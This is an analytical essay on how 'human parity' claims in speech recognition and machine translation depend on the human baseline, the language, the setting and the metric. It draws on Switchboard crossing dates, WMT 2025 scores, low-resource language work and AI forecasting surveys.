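The choice of listener matters most when few people can understand the speaker at all. In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker*, Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues (2026) built a recogniser for one Czech teenager. A spinal injury had left the teenager paralysed in all four limbs, with severely impaired control of the speech muscles and a permanent breathing opening in the windpipe. Whisper large-v3 recognised none of the teenager's words correctly.

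The team trained a small version of Whisper on ordinary Czech, then on Czech speech altered to resemble the teenager's, and finally on about 27 hours of the teenager's own recordings. Reading prepared sentences aloud had bored and discouraged the teenager, so the team used a language model to write conversations about the teenager's interests and had a synthetic voice play the other part. These sessions yielded almost twice as many words as reading sessions.

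The team compared the recogniser with people by playing 25 recordings, each one to three words long, to eight strangers and four of the speaker's assistants. The score is a character error rate (CER), which is calculated like WER but counts characters instead of words. Like WER, it can exceed 100%.

| Listener | CER |
|---|---|
| Eight strangers, average | 118% |
| Four assistants, average | 71% |
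| Personalised recogniser | 56.5% |
| Best assistant | 42% |

The recogniser beat the strangers easily and the average assistant by a statistically significant margin, but the best assistant was significantly better than the recogniser. The other three assistants averaged about 80%. Whether the machine appears better than people therefore depends on which listener it is compared with. The best assistant was one of the researchers and had prepared the recordings, so they knew what the speaker was likely to say and had practised understanding the voice without seeing the face.

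Neither choice of listener is obviously right. The recogniser had trained on similar conversations, so comparing it with a person who had also practised is reasonable. But a teacher or classmate meeting the speaker for the first time would understand almost nothing, so even a recogniser that makes many errors could help them. In daily life, assistants can also watch the speaker's lips and ask whether they have understood, which the test did not allow. Nadrchal and colleagues report that the speaker found the system helpful, and that its delay of about 2.5 seconds was shorter than the time most listeners need to work out what the speaker has said.

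The recogniser's accuracy also depended on the setting. Its CER was 43% on scripted conversations and 64% on a spontaneous one. A version trained only on the speaker's voice, without the ordinary and altered Czech, did equally well on the scripted conversations but had a CER of 95% on the spontaneous one.

### What training data has to do with it

Differences in training data explain much of the variation between languages. A recogniser has to learn how a language's sounds correspond to its written words, and most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have little transcribed speech to learn from. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Meta that covers more than 1,600 languages. The paper groups the languages by how much transcribed speech was available for training.

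| Transcribed speech | Languages | Average CER | Languages with CER below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 3.1% | 95% |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | Under 5% | 95% |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 18.0% | 36% |

The system can also attempt a language it was not trained on if a user supplies a few transcribed recordings. With ten examples, the average character error rate on 32 such languages was 14.4%, compared with 26.3% for a simpler design without examples. A community could therefore start using the system before anyone has collected hours of transcribed speech.

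A character error rate (CER) of 10% is a modest standard, because half of the words contain an error if words average five letters and each wrong letter falls in a different word. The figures also compare the system only with other machines, not with human transcribers. But they show that a test on a few major languages can be misleading. On eight languages with plenty of data, Whisper large-v3 was slightly more accurate than Meta's system, with a CER of 2.0% against 2.4%. On 81 languages, Whisper's average CER was 22.6%, against 5.6% for Meta's system.

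In translation, understanding a language is easier than writing it. Someone who knows Spanish can often follow a Portuguese newspaper but would make many mistakes writing Portuguese. Language models have a similar problem with languages that are rare in their training text. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) tested models on translating the Bible from English into 1,560 languages, and found that many could interpret rare languages but produced text that barely resembled those languages.

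Meta's team reports "non-trivial" performance for its system when translating from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200. By the team's own standard, the number of languages that models understand well enough rose from about 200 to more than 400. Neither count means that the system translates as well as a person. Much of the text available for rare languages is religious or formal, so a good score on Bible translation may not carry over to conversation.

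Nheengatu, an Amazonian language with 6,000 to 10,000 speakers, is not even among the 1,600 languages. In *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026) assembled the largest collection of paired Portuguese and Nheengatu sentences, with about 14,500 pairs, compared with the 18 million Chinese-English pairs that Microsoft's 2018 system started with. The collection draws heavily on the Brazilian constitution, which 15 Indigenous translators spent two years translating.

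Carraro and colleagues later added 3,408 translation pairs, including transcribed conversation. The chrF++ score for translating speech rose by 24 to 27 points out of 100, while the scores for written text hardly changed. This metric measures how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a reference, so it has the same weakness as BLEU. Nheengatu also has at least four spelling traditions, and a good translation can lose points for following a different one from the reference. The team therefore did not treat any particular score as evidence that the translations were usable.

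### Small and large languages at WMT 2025

WMT's 2025 evaluation is more informative about parity because annotators scored human and machine translations of the same texts, including texts in languages with little training data. Scores run from 0 to 100. The last column shows the correlation between annotators' scores for the same translations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| English to | Human | Best machine | Agreement |
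|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.36 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) | 0.23 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.28 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | 0.96 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.53 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.69 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.85 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.17 |

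Every difference between human and machine in the table is statistically significant. Scores for different languages are not comparable because each language had its own annotators and translators. For example, the 94.9 for Bhojpuri does not mean that Gemini writes better Bhojpuri than Russian.

The amount of training data does not fully predict whether human or machine translation does better. Human translators did better in Icelandic and Estonian, as expected for small languages, but also in Japanese, which has an enormous amount of text. The machine did better in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal with little training data, and Bhojpuri's similarity to Hindi may have helped. The result also depends on the quality of the human translation, and an automatic check of the human translations had rated the Russian one lowest.

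Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system for most languages, but when translating into Egyptian Arabic it scored 60.6, nearly 18 points below the human translation. GPT-4.1 came within 1.5 points of the human score. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, instead of the Egyptian dialect.

In Maasai, Gemini ranks first on its own, significantly ahead of the professional translation, although the gap is 0.2 points and both scores are below 10. Kocmi and colleagues consider the machine translations largely unusable, and some systems wrote Swahili instead of Maasai. The professional translation's score of 9.6 also raises doubts about the measurement. Either the translation was very poor, or the four annotators did not score it reliably. They agreed very little with one another, although correlations tend to be low when almost every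 score is close to zero. A machine could claim at least parity in Maasai by Microsoft's 2018 standard, even though a Maasai speaker might be unable to use its translations.

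## Why was the crossing gradual and hard to date?

Whether a machine matches people depends on the language, the accent and the setting. But even on one set of recordings, the date when machines caught up depends on which human error rate is used as the benchmark. The telephone calls from NIST's 2000 test are the clearest example, because several laboratories published results on them for two decades.

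### Crossing dates for telephone calls

The table gives the first published system to reach each human word error rate (WER).

| Calls | Human baseline | First system to reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 9.6% (quick transcripts compared with each other) | IBM, 8.0% | May 2015 |
| Switchboard | 5.9% (Microsoft's transcription vendor) | Microsoft, 5.9% | October 2016 |
| Switchboard | 5.1% (IBM's best transcriber) | Microsoft, 5.1% | August 2017 |
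| Switchboard | 4.1% (careful transcripts compared with each other) | None; the record is IBM's 4.3%, from May 2021 | Not reached |
| CallHome | 11.3% (Microsoft's transcription vendor) | Microsoft, 11.1% | October 2016 |
| CallHome | 6.8% (IBM's best transcriber) | IBM, 6.8% | May 2021 |

The 9.6% and 4.1% come from the calls NIST used in 2003, a different test set, as Xiong and colleagues pointed out when they cited similar figures in 2016. They are therefore only roughly comparable with results on the 2000 calls. Results on the 2003 calls support the same conclusion, since IBM's 2021 system had error rates of 5.9% and 7.2% on the two parts of that test, both between 4.1% and 9.6%.

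Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, reported the 8.0%. The lowest earlier rate in their comparison was 10.4%. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, reported the 5.1%. Their system's language models used the rest of the conversation, so it had some of the context that IBM's transcribers had and Microsoft's 2016 system lacked. In 2022, Faria and colleagues still gave 4.3% as the best published result. Their corrections lowered it to 2.3%, but that does not count as reaching 4.1%, because nobody has rescored the human transcripts behind that figure in the same way.

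Switching from Microsoft's human baseline to IBM's delays the crossing by ten months on Switchboard and by more than four and a half years on CallHome. Even within IBM's small group, the date depends on which transcriber is used. Microsoft's system beat one transcriber's unchecked work, which had a WER of 6.1% on Switchboard, in October 2016, but no system matched the best transcriber's checked work until August 2017.

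The dates also refer to research systems, which the public could not use. When Faria and colleagues tested four commercial services in early 2022, the most accurate had a WER of 8.25% on Switchboard under the original scoring rules. That was still above the 5.9% of Microsoft's transcription vendor, which a research system had reached more than five years earlier. Some of the difference reflects advantages that research systems had on this test. Even so, the date when machines caught up can differ by years depending on whether it refers to the best laboratory system or one that people can buy.

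### How long a steady decline takes

Progress in speech recognition is easiest to describe as a relative reduction. If errors fall by a share r each year, the time needed to get from one human error rate, h₁, to a lower one, h₂, is

t = ln(h₁ / h₂) / −ln(1 − r)

Halving the errors means h₁ / h₂ = 2. This takes 0.693 / 0.105 = 6.6 years if errors fall 10% a year, and 0.693 / 0.223 = 3.1 years if they fall 20% a year. The next table applies the formula to the human ranges above.

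| Human range | At 10% a year | At 20% a year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 9.6% to 4.1% | 8.1 years | 3.8 years | Entered by May 2015, not yet crossed in May 2021 |
| Switchboard, 5.9% to 5.1% | 1.4 years | 0.7 years | 10 months |
| CallHome, 11.3% to 6.8% | 4.8 years | 2.3 years | 4 years 7 months |

A machine can therefore spend most of a decade better than some competent transcribers and worse than others, even if it improves at a steady pace with no slowdown near the human level. On CallHome, errors fell by almost exactly 10% a year between the two crossings.

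On Switchboard the pace was much less even. Saon and colleagues give Cambridge University's WER on these calls in 2000 as 19.3%. Errors fell by an average of 5.6% a year from then until 2015, when the WER was 8.0%. They fell by 18% a year from 2015 to August 2017, and by only about 4% a year from then until 2021. *Learning string edit distance* puts the WER on Switchboard at above 45% in the summer of 1996, when the same technology had under 5% on read speech. A fall from 45% to 5.1% over the next 21 years averages about 10% a year, but the 1996 figure comes from different calls, which were probably harder.

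Faults in the reference transcript explain part of the slowdown after 2017. Correcting them lowered the error rate of IBM's 2021 system by about 1.7 percentage points. If they had added as much to the error rate of Microsoft's 2017 system, the true error rate fell from about 3.4% in 2017 to 2.6% in 2021, or 7% a year. Researchers had also begun to move to other tests, so fewer were trying to lower the error rate on this one.

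Whether IBM's 2015 forecast came true depends on the baseline used for human accuracy. Saon and colleagues extrapolated from past progress and wrote that machines could reach human accuracy on Switchboard "within the next decade". They took the human error rate to be about 4%, half their system's 8.0%. A relative reduction of 10% a year would have closed that gap around the end of 2021. The record of 4.3% in May 2021 was close to that schedule, although no published result of 4% is known. By Microsoft's baseline, the forecast came true after 17 months.

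The IBM team also overestimated how much training data human accuracy would require. It thought several orders of magnitude more would probably be needed, but Tüske and colleagues set the 2021 record with about 2,000 hours of speech, roughly what IBM had used in 2015. A version trained on only 300 hours had a WER of 5.0%, slightly below that of IBM's best transcriber. On CallHome, though, the same version's WER was 10.0%, far above the transcriber's 6.8%.

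### Was the crossing quick after all?

One can also read the same record as a fast crossing. The range from 9.6% to 4.1% is wide mainly because of its two ends, which come from other calls and count the mistakes in both transcripts being compared. Two teams measured professional transcribers on the test calls themselves, and their baselines for Switchboard were only 0.8 points apart. Machine error rates stayed above both baselines for more than 20 years, then crossed the gap between them in ten months, about five years after deep networks first did well on telephone calls.

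The pace of improvement at the time supports this reading. Errors were falling by 18% a year, about three times as fast as between 2000 and 2015. Judged by Switchboard results alone, machines went from clearly worse than professionals in spring 2015 to level with the best of IBM's transcribers in summer 2017.

But the narrow range comes from a select group of transcribers. Both teams hired professionals whose work someone else checked, and IBM's supplier had chosen its transcribers for their past work. Faria and colleagues ordered transcripts of the same calls from ordinary services and found error rates from 4.3% to 13%, although the two highest may be somewhat inflated. A machine whose error rate fell by 10% a year would need about ten years to cross that range. Under the same scoring, the four commercial recognisers they tested had error rates from 4.5% to 9.7%. None beat the best human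 order, only one beat the second-best, and all four beat the two worst.

Reference errors also make the range of human error rates look narrower than it is. If about 1.7 percentage points of each rate came from errors in the reference, the rates of 5.9% and 5.1% would become 4.2% and 3.4%. The less accurate transcribers would then have made 24% more errors than the best, compared with 16% before the correction. A machine whose error rate fell 10% a year would need two years to go from matching the less accurate transcribers to matching the best.

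The view that speech recognition systems quickly crossed the human error rate is right for professionals transcribing calls between strangers. It is wrong for CallHome, where the measured human error rates were far apart and the crossing took most of five years. It also has little bearing on people in general.

### Why no single event settles it

People have to choose how to combine the different qualities of a transcript or translation into an overall judgment, and they choose differently. In chess, the rules combine every strength and weakness into a win, a loss or a draw. When IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, nobody had to decide how much a good opening was worth compared with a good endgame.

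The English to Russian texts that Popov and colleagues re-examined are a good example. The Dubformer system led the human translation by 2.8 points in accuracy and trailed it by 3.0 points in fluency. Suppose a reader gives accuracy a weight of w and fluency the remaining 1 − w. The reader will prefer the machine if

2.8w > 3.0(1 − w), or w > 0.52

Readers who care mostly about accuracy should already prefer the machine, and those who care mostly about fluency should prefer the translator. If a later version gained only one point in fluency, the threshold would drop to 0.42, and another point would lower it to 0.26. More readers would come to prefer the machine with each version, rather than all at once, and those who care almost entirely about fluency would switch last.

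The human translations used for comparison also vary. On the same article, a machine may surpass a casual bilingual years before it surpasses an agency translator on a deadline or an expert whose work a second expert revises. Zouhar and colleagues write that machine translation has sometimes been credited with "layman human parity" in languages with plenty of data. That phrase specifies an ordinary person, but the yearly WMT rankings compare machines with translations by hired professionals, so they don't show when machines passed the layman.

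The scores also lack fixed meanings. Zouhar and colleagues ask what it means for a translation to be 90% correct, and illustrate the problem with a passage from the 2026 WMT test, apparently about a racehorse that was "travelling beautifully". Google Translate's Czech version describes the horse as going on a journey. Human annotators gave it 70 out of 100, compared with 90 for the human translation and for Gemini's, and 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. An automatic metric scored Google's version highest of the four, at 86.0, with the human translation at 84.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol's at 83.2. The annotators and the metric therefore disagreed about which machine outperformed the human translator on this passage.

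Averages also hide rare, serious errors. Suppose that human translators reverse the meaning of one sentence in 1,000, that a machine reverses three in 1,000, and that each reversed sentence scores 0 instead of 100. The machine's extra errors lower its average by only 0.2 points, so slightly smoother wording elsewhere could put it ahead. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a test of averages would need about 245,000 judgments per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. Counting reversed sentences would take about 7,800 sentences from each side for the same chance, if the checkers caught every one. Most parity claims rest on tests far smaller than either of these.

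Such errors may explain why many people still consider machine translation unreliable despite its high scores. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that a single critical failure can destroy a user's trust. For those users, machine translation reached human parity when its serious errors became as rare as a good translator's, and few evaluations are large enough to find that date.

### The objection to the words themselves

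Some critics object to the terms as well as the tests. In *On "Human Parity" and "Super Human Performance" in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Thierry Poibeau (2022) argued that both expressions are misleading. Researchers had supported them only for a few languages, particular kinds of documents and fairly literal translation, whereas human translators do much more than a system's output reflects. Poibeau also saw an ethical problem in how developers advertise such results, wanted a better account of what human translators can do, and did not consider replacing them a desirable goal.

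Experience with speech recognition supports the worry about advertising. *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022) notes that the public sometimes took the human error rates for Switchboard, 5.1% to 5.9%, as human error rates in general. The paper studied recorded interviews about people's lives, for which no human error rate had been published. The term "super-human" is even more misleading, because it suggests performance no person could reach. The speech system described that way in 2020 had a WER only 0.1 points below that of one careful transcriber.

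Comparing machines with people remains useful when the claim includes the comparison's limits. A buyer can learn something from "This system made as many errors as our usual transcription supplier on English calls between strangers" that they can't learn from a WER of 5.9%. Human results also give readers a reference point for scores. For example, a translation's score of 84 is hard to interpret until one knows that a professional's translation of the same text also scored 84. If researchers stopped making these comparisons to avoid exaggerated headlines, users would lose their most understandable measure of quality.

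Poibeau's objection therefore applies more to the wording of these claims than to the measurements. A phrase such as "human parity" leaves out which people the system was compared with, on what material, and by what test, and whether the claim is true depends on those details. Including them makes a worse headline but allows others to check the claim.

### What forecasters had to specify

People who forecast AI progress face the same problem, because a question about human-level translation has no answer until someone specifies which human. In May and June 2016, a few months before Microsoft's first parity claim, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers, of whom 352 responded, and asked a random subset about each milestone. Three of the milestones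 show how the human standard varied.

| Task | Human standard | Conditions | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate text | Someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation | Most types of text and most popular languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic | 8 years (2024) |
| Transcribe speech | A typical human | A variety of accents, in a noisy environment | 7.8 years (2024) |
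| Translate a newly discovered language | A team of human experts | Only one other document, available in both languages | 16.6 years (about 2033) |

The first two set a lower standard than Microsoft's claims did, since neither mentions a professional. But the transcription milestone was harder in one respect, because Switchboard has little noise and few strong accents. These details quickly disappeared from summaries. The paper's abstract says that researchers expect AI to "outperform humans" at translating languages by 2024, although the translation question asked only for work about as good as an unskilled bilingual's. The caption of the paper's main chart describes every milestone as matching or surpassing experts or professionals.

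The forecasts look fairly good when measured against their wording. By 2024, the best language models ranked level with or above professional translations in many language pairs at WMT. An unskilled bilingual would presumably do worse than a professional, so machines had probably reached the translation milestone by then in the major languages. In transcription, Whisper came close to professional services on varied English recordings in 2022. In a 2026 experiment, modern recognisers made far fewer errors in noise than ordinary listeners. The requirement about accents is harder to judge because few studies measure how well a typical person transcribes accented speech.

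People who graded the forecasts in 2023 did not find the answers obvious. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists transcription as achieved in 2022 in one table, but as not yet achieved in the next two. All three list translation as not achieved. Others who graded the same list disagreed about both tasks, partly over whether the machine had to match a typical person or the best professionals, although the question specified "a typical human".

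Across the whole list, Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that the researchers had expected nine milestones by early 2023 and that ten had happened. He gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.19. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Making every forecast later or earlier by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27.

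Later surveys suggest that some of this accuracy was luck. Grace's team asked the same questions again in 2022 and 2023, including those about tasks that AI might already have mastered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that forecasts had moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks comparable with 2016. According to Alexander, the median date for translation moved from 2023 to 2027, and for transcription from 2026 to 2027. His 2016 dates differ from those in the table above, by two years for transcription, because the two sources summarise the same answers differently.

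Half of the 32 medians Alexander lists for the 2022 survey fall in 2027, exactly five years ahead. Many respondents probably chose a reasonable-sounding round number instead of working out how far a particular system was from a particular person. Alexander makes a similar point about forecasts that stay the same number of years away no matter when people are asked.

The later surveys did specify which machine they meant. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not it chose to. This definition removes the gap between research systems and products, but a milestone can then count as reached before anyone has built or tested the system.

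A forecast can also be judged false because its author later reads it more broadly. In a list of predictions for 2017, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be "essentially solved" by the end of the year. He defined this as beating humans on most recognised benchmarks, such as seven out of ten that experts might suggest. That year, Microsoft's system matched the best of IBM's transcribers on Switchboard. Brundage still marked the prediction false, without consulting experts, because it seemed clearly wrong for "a broad sense" of human-level speech recognition.
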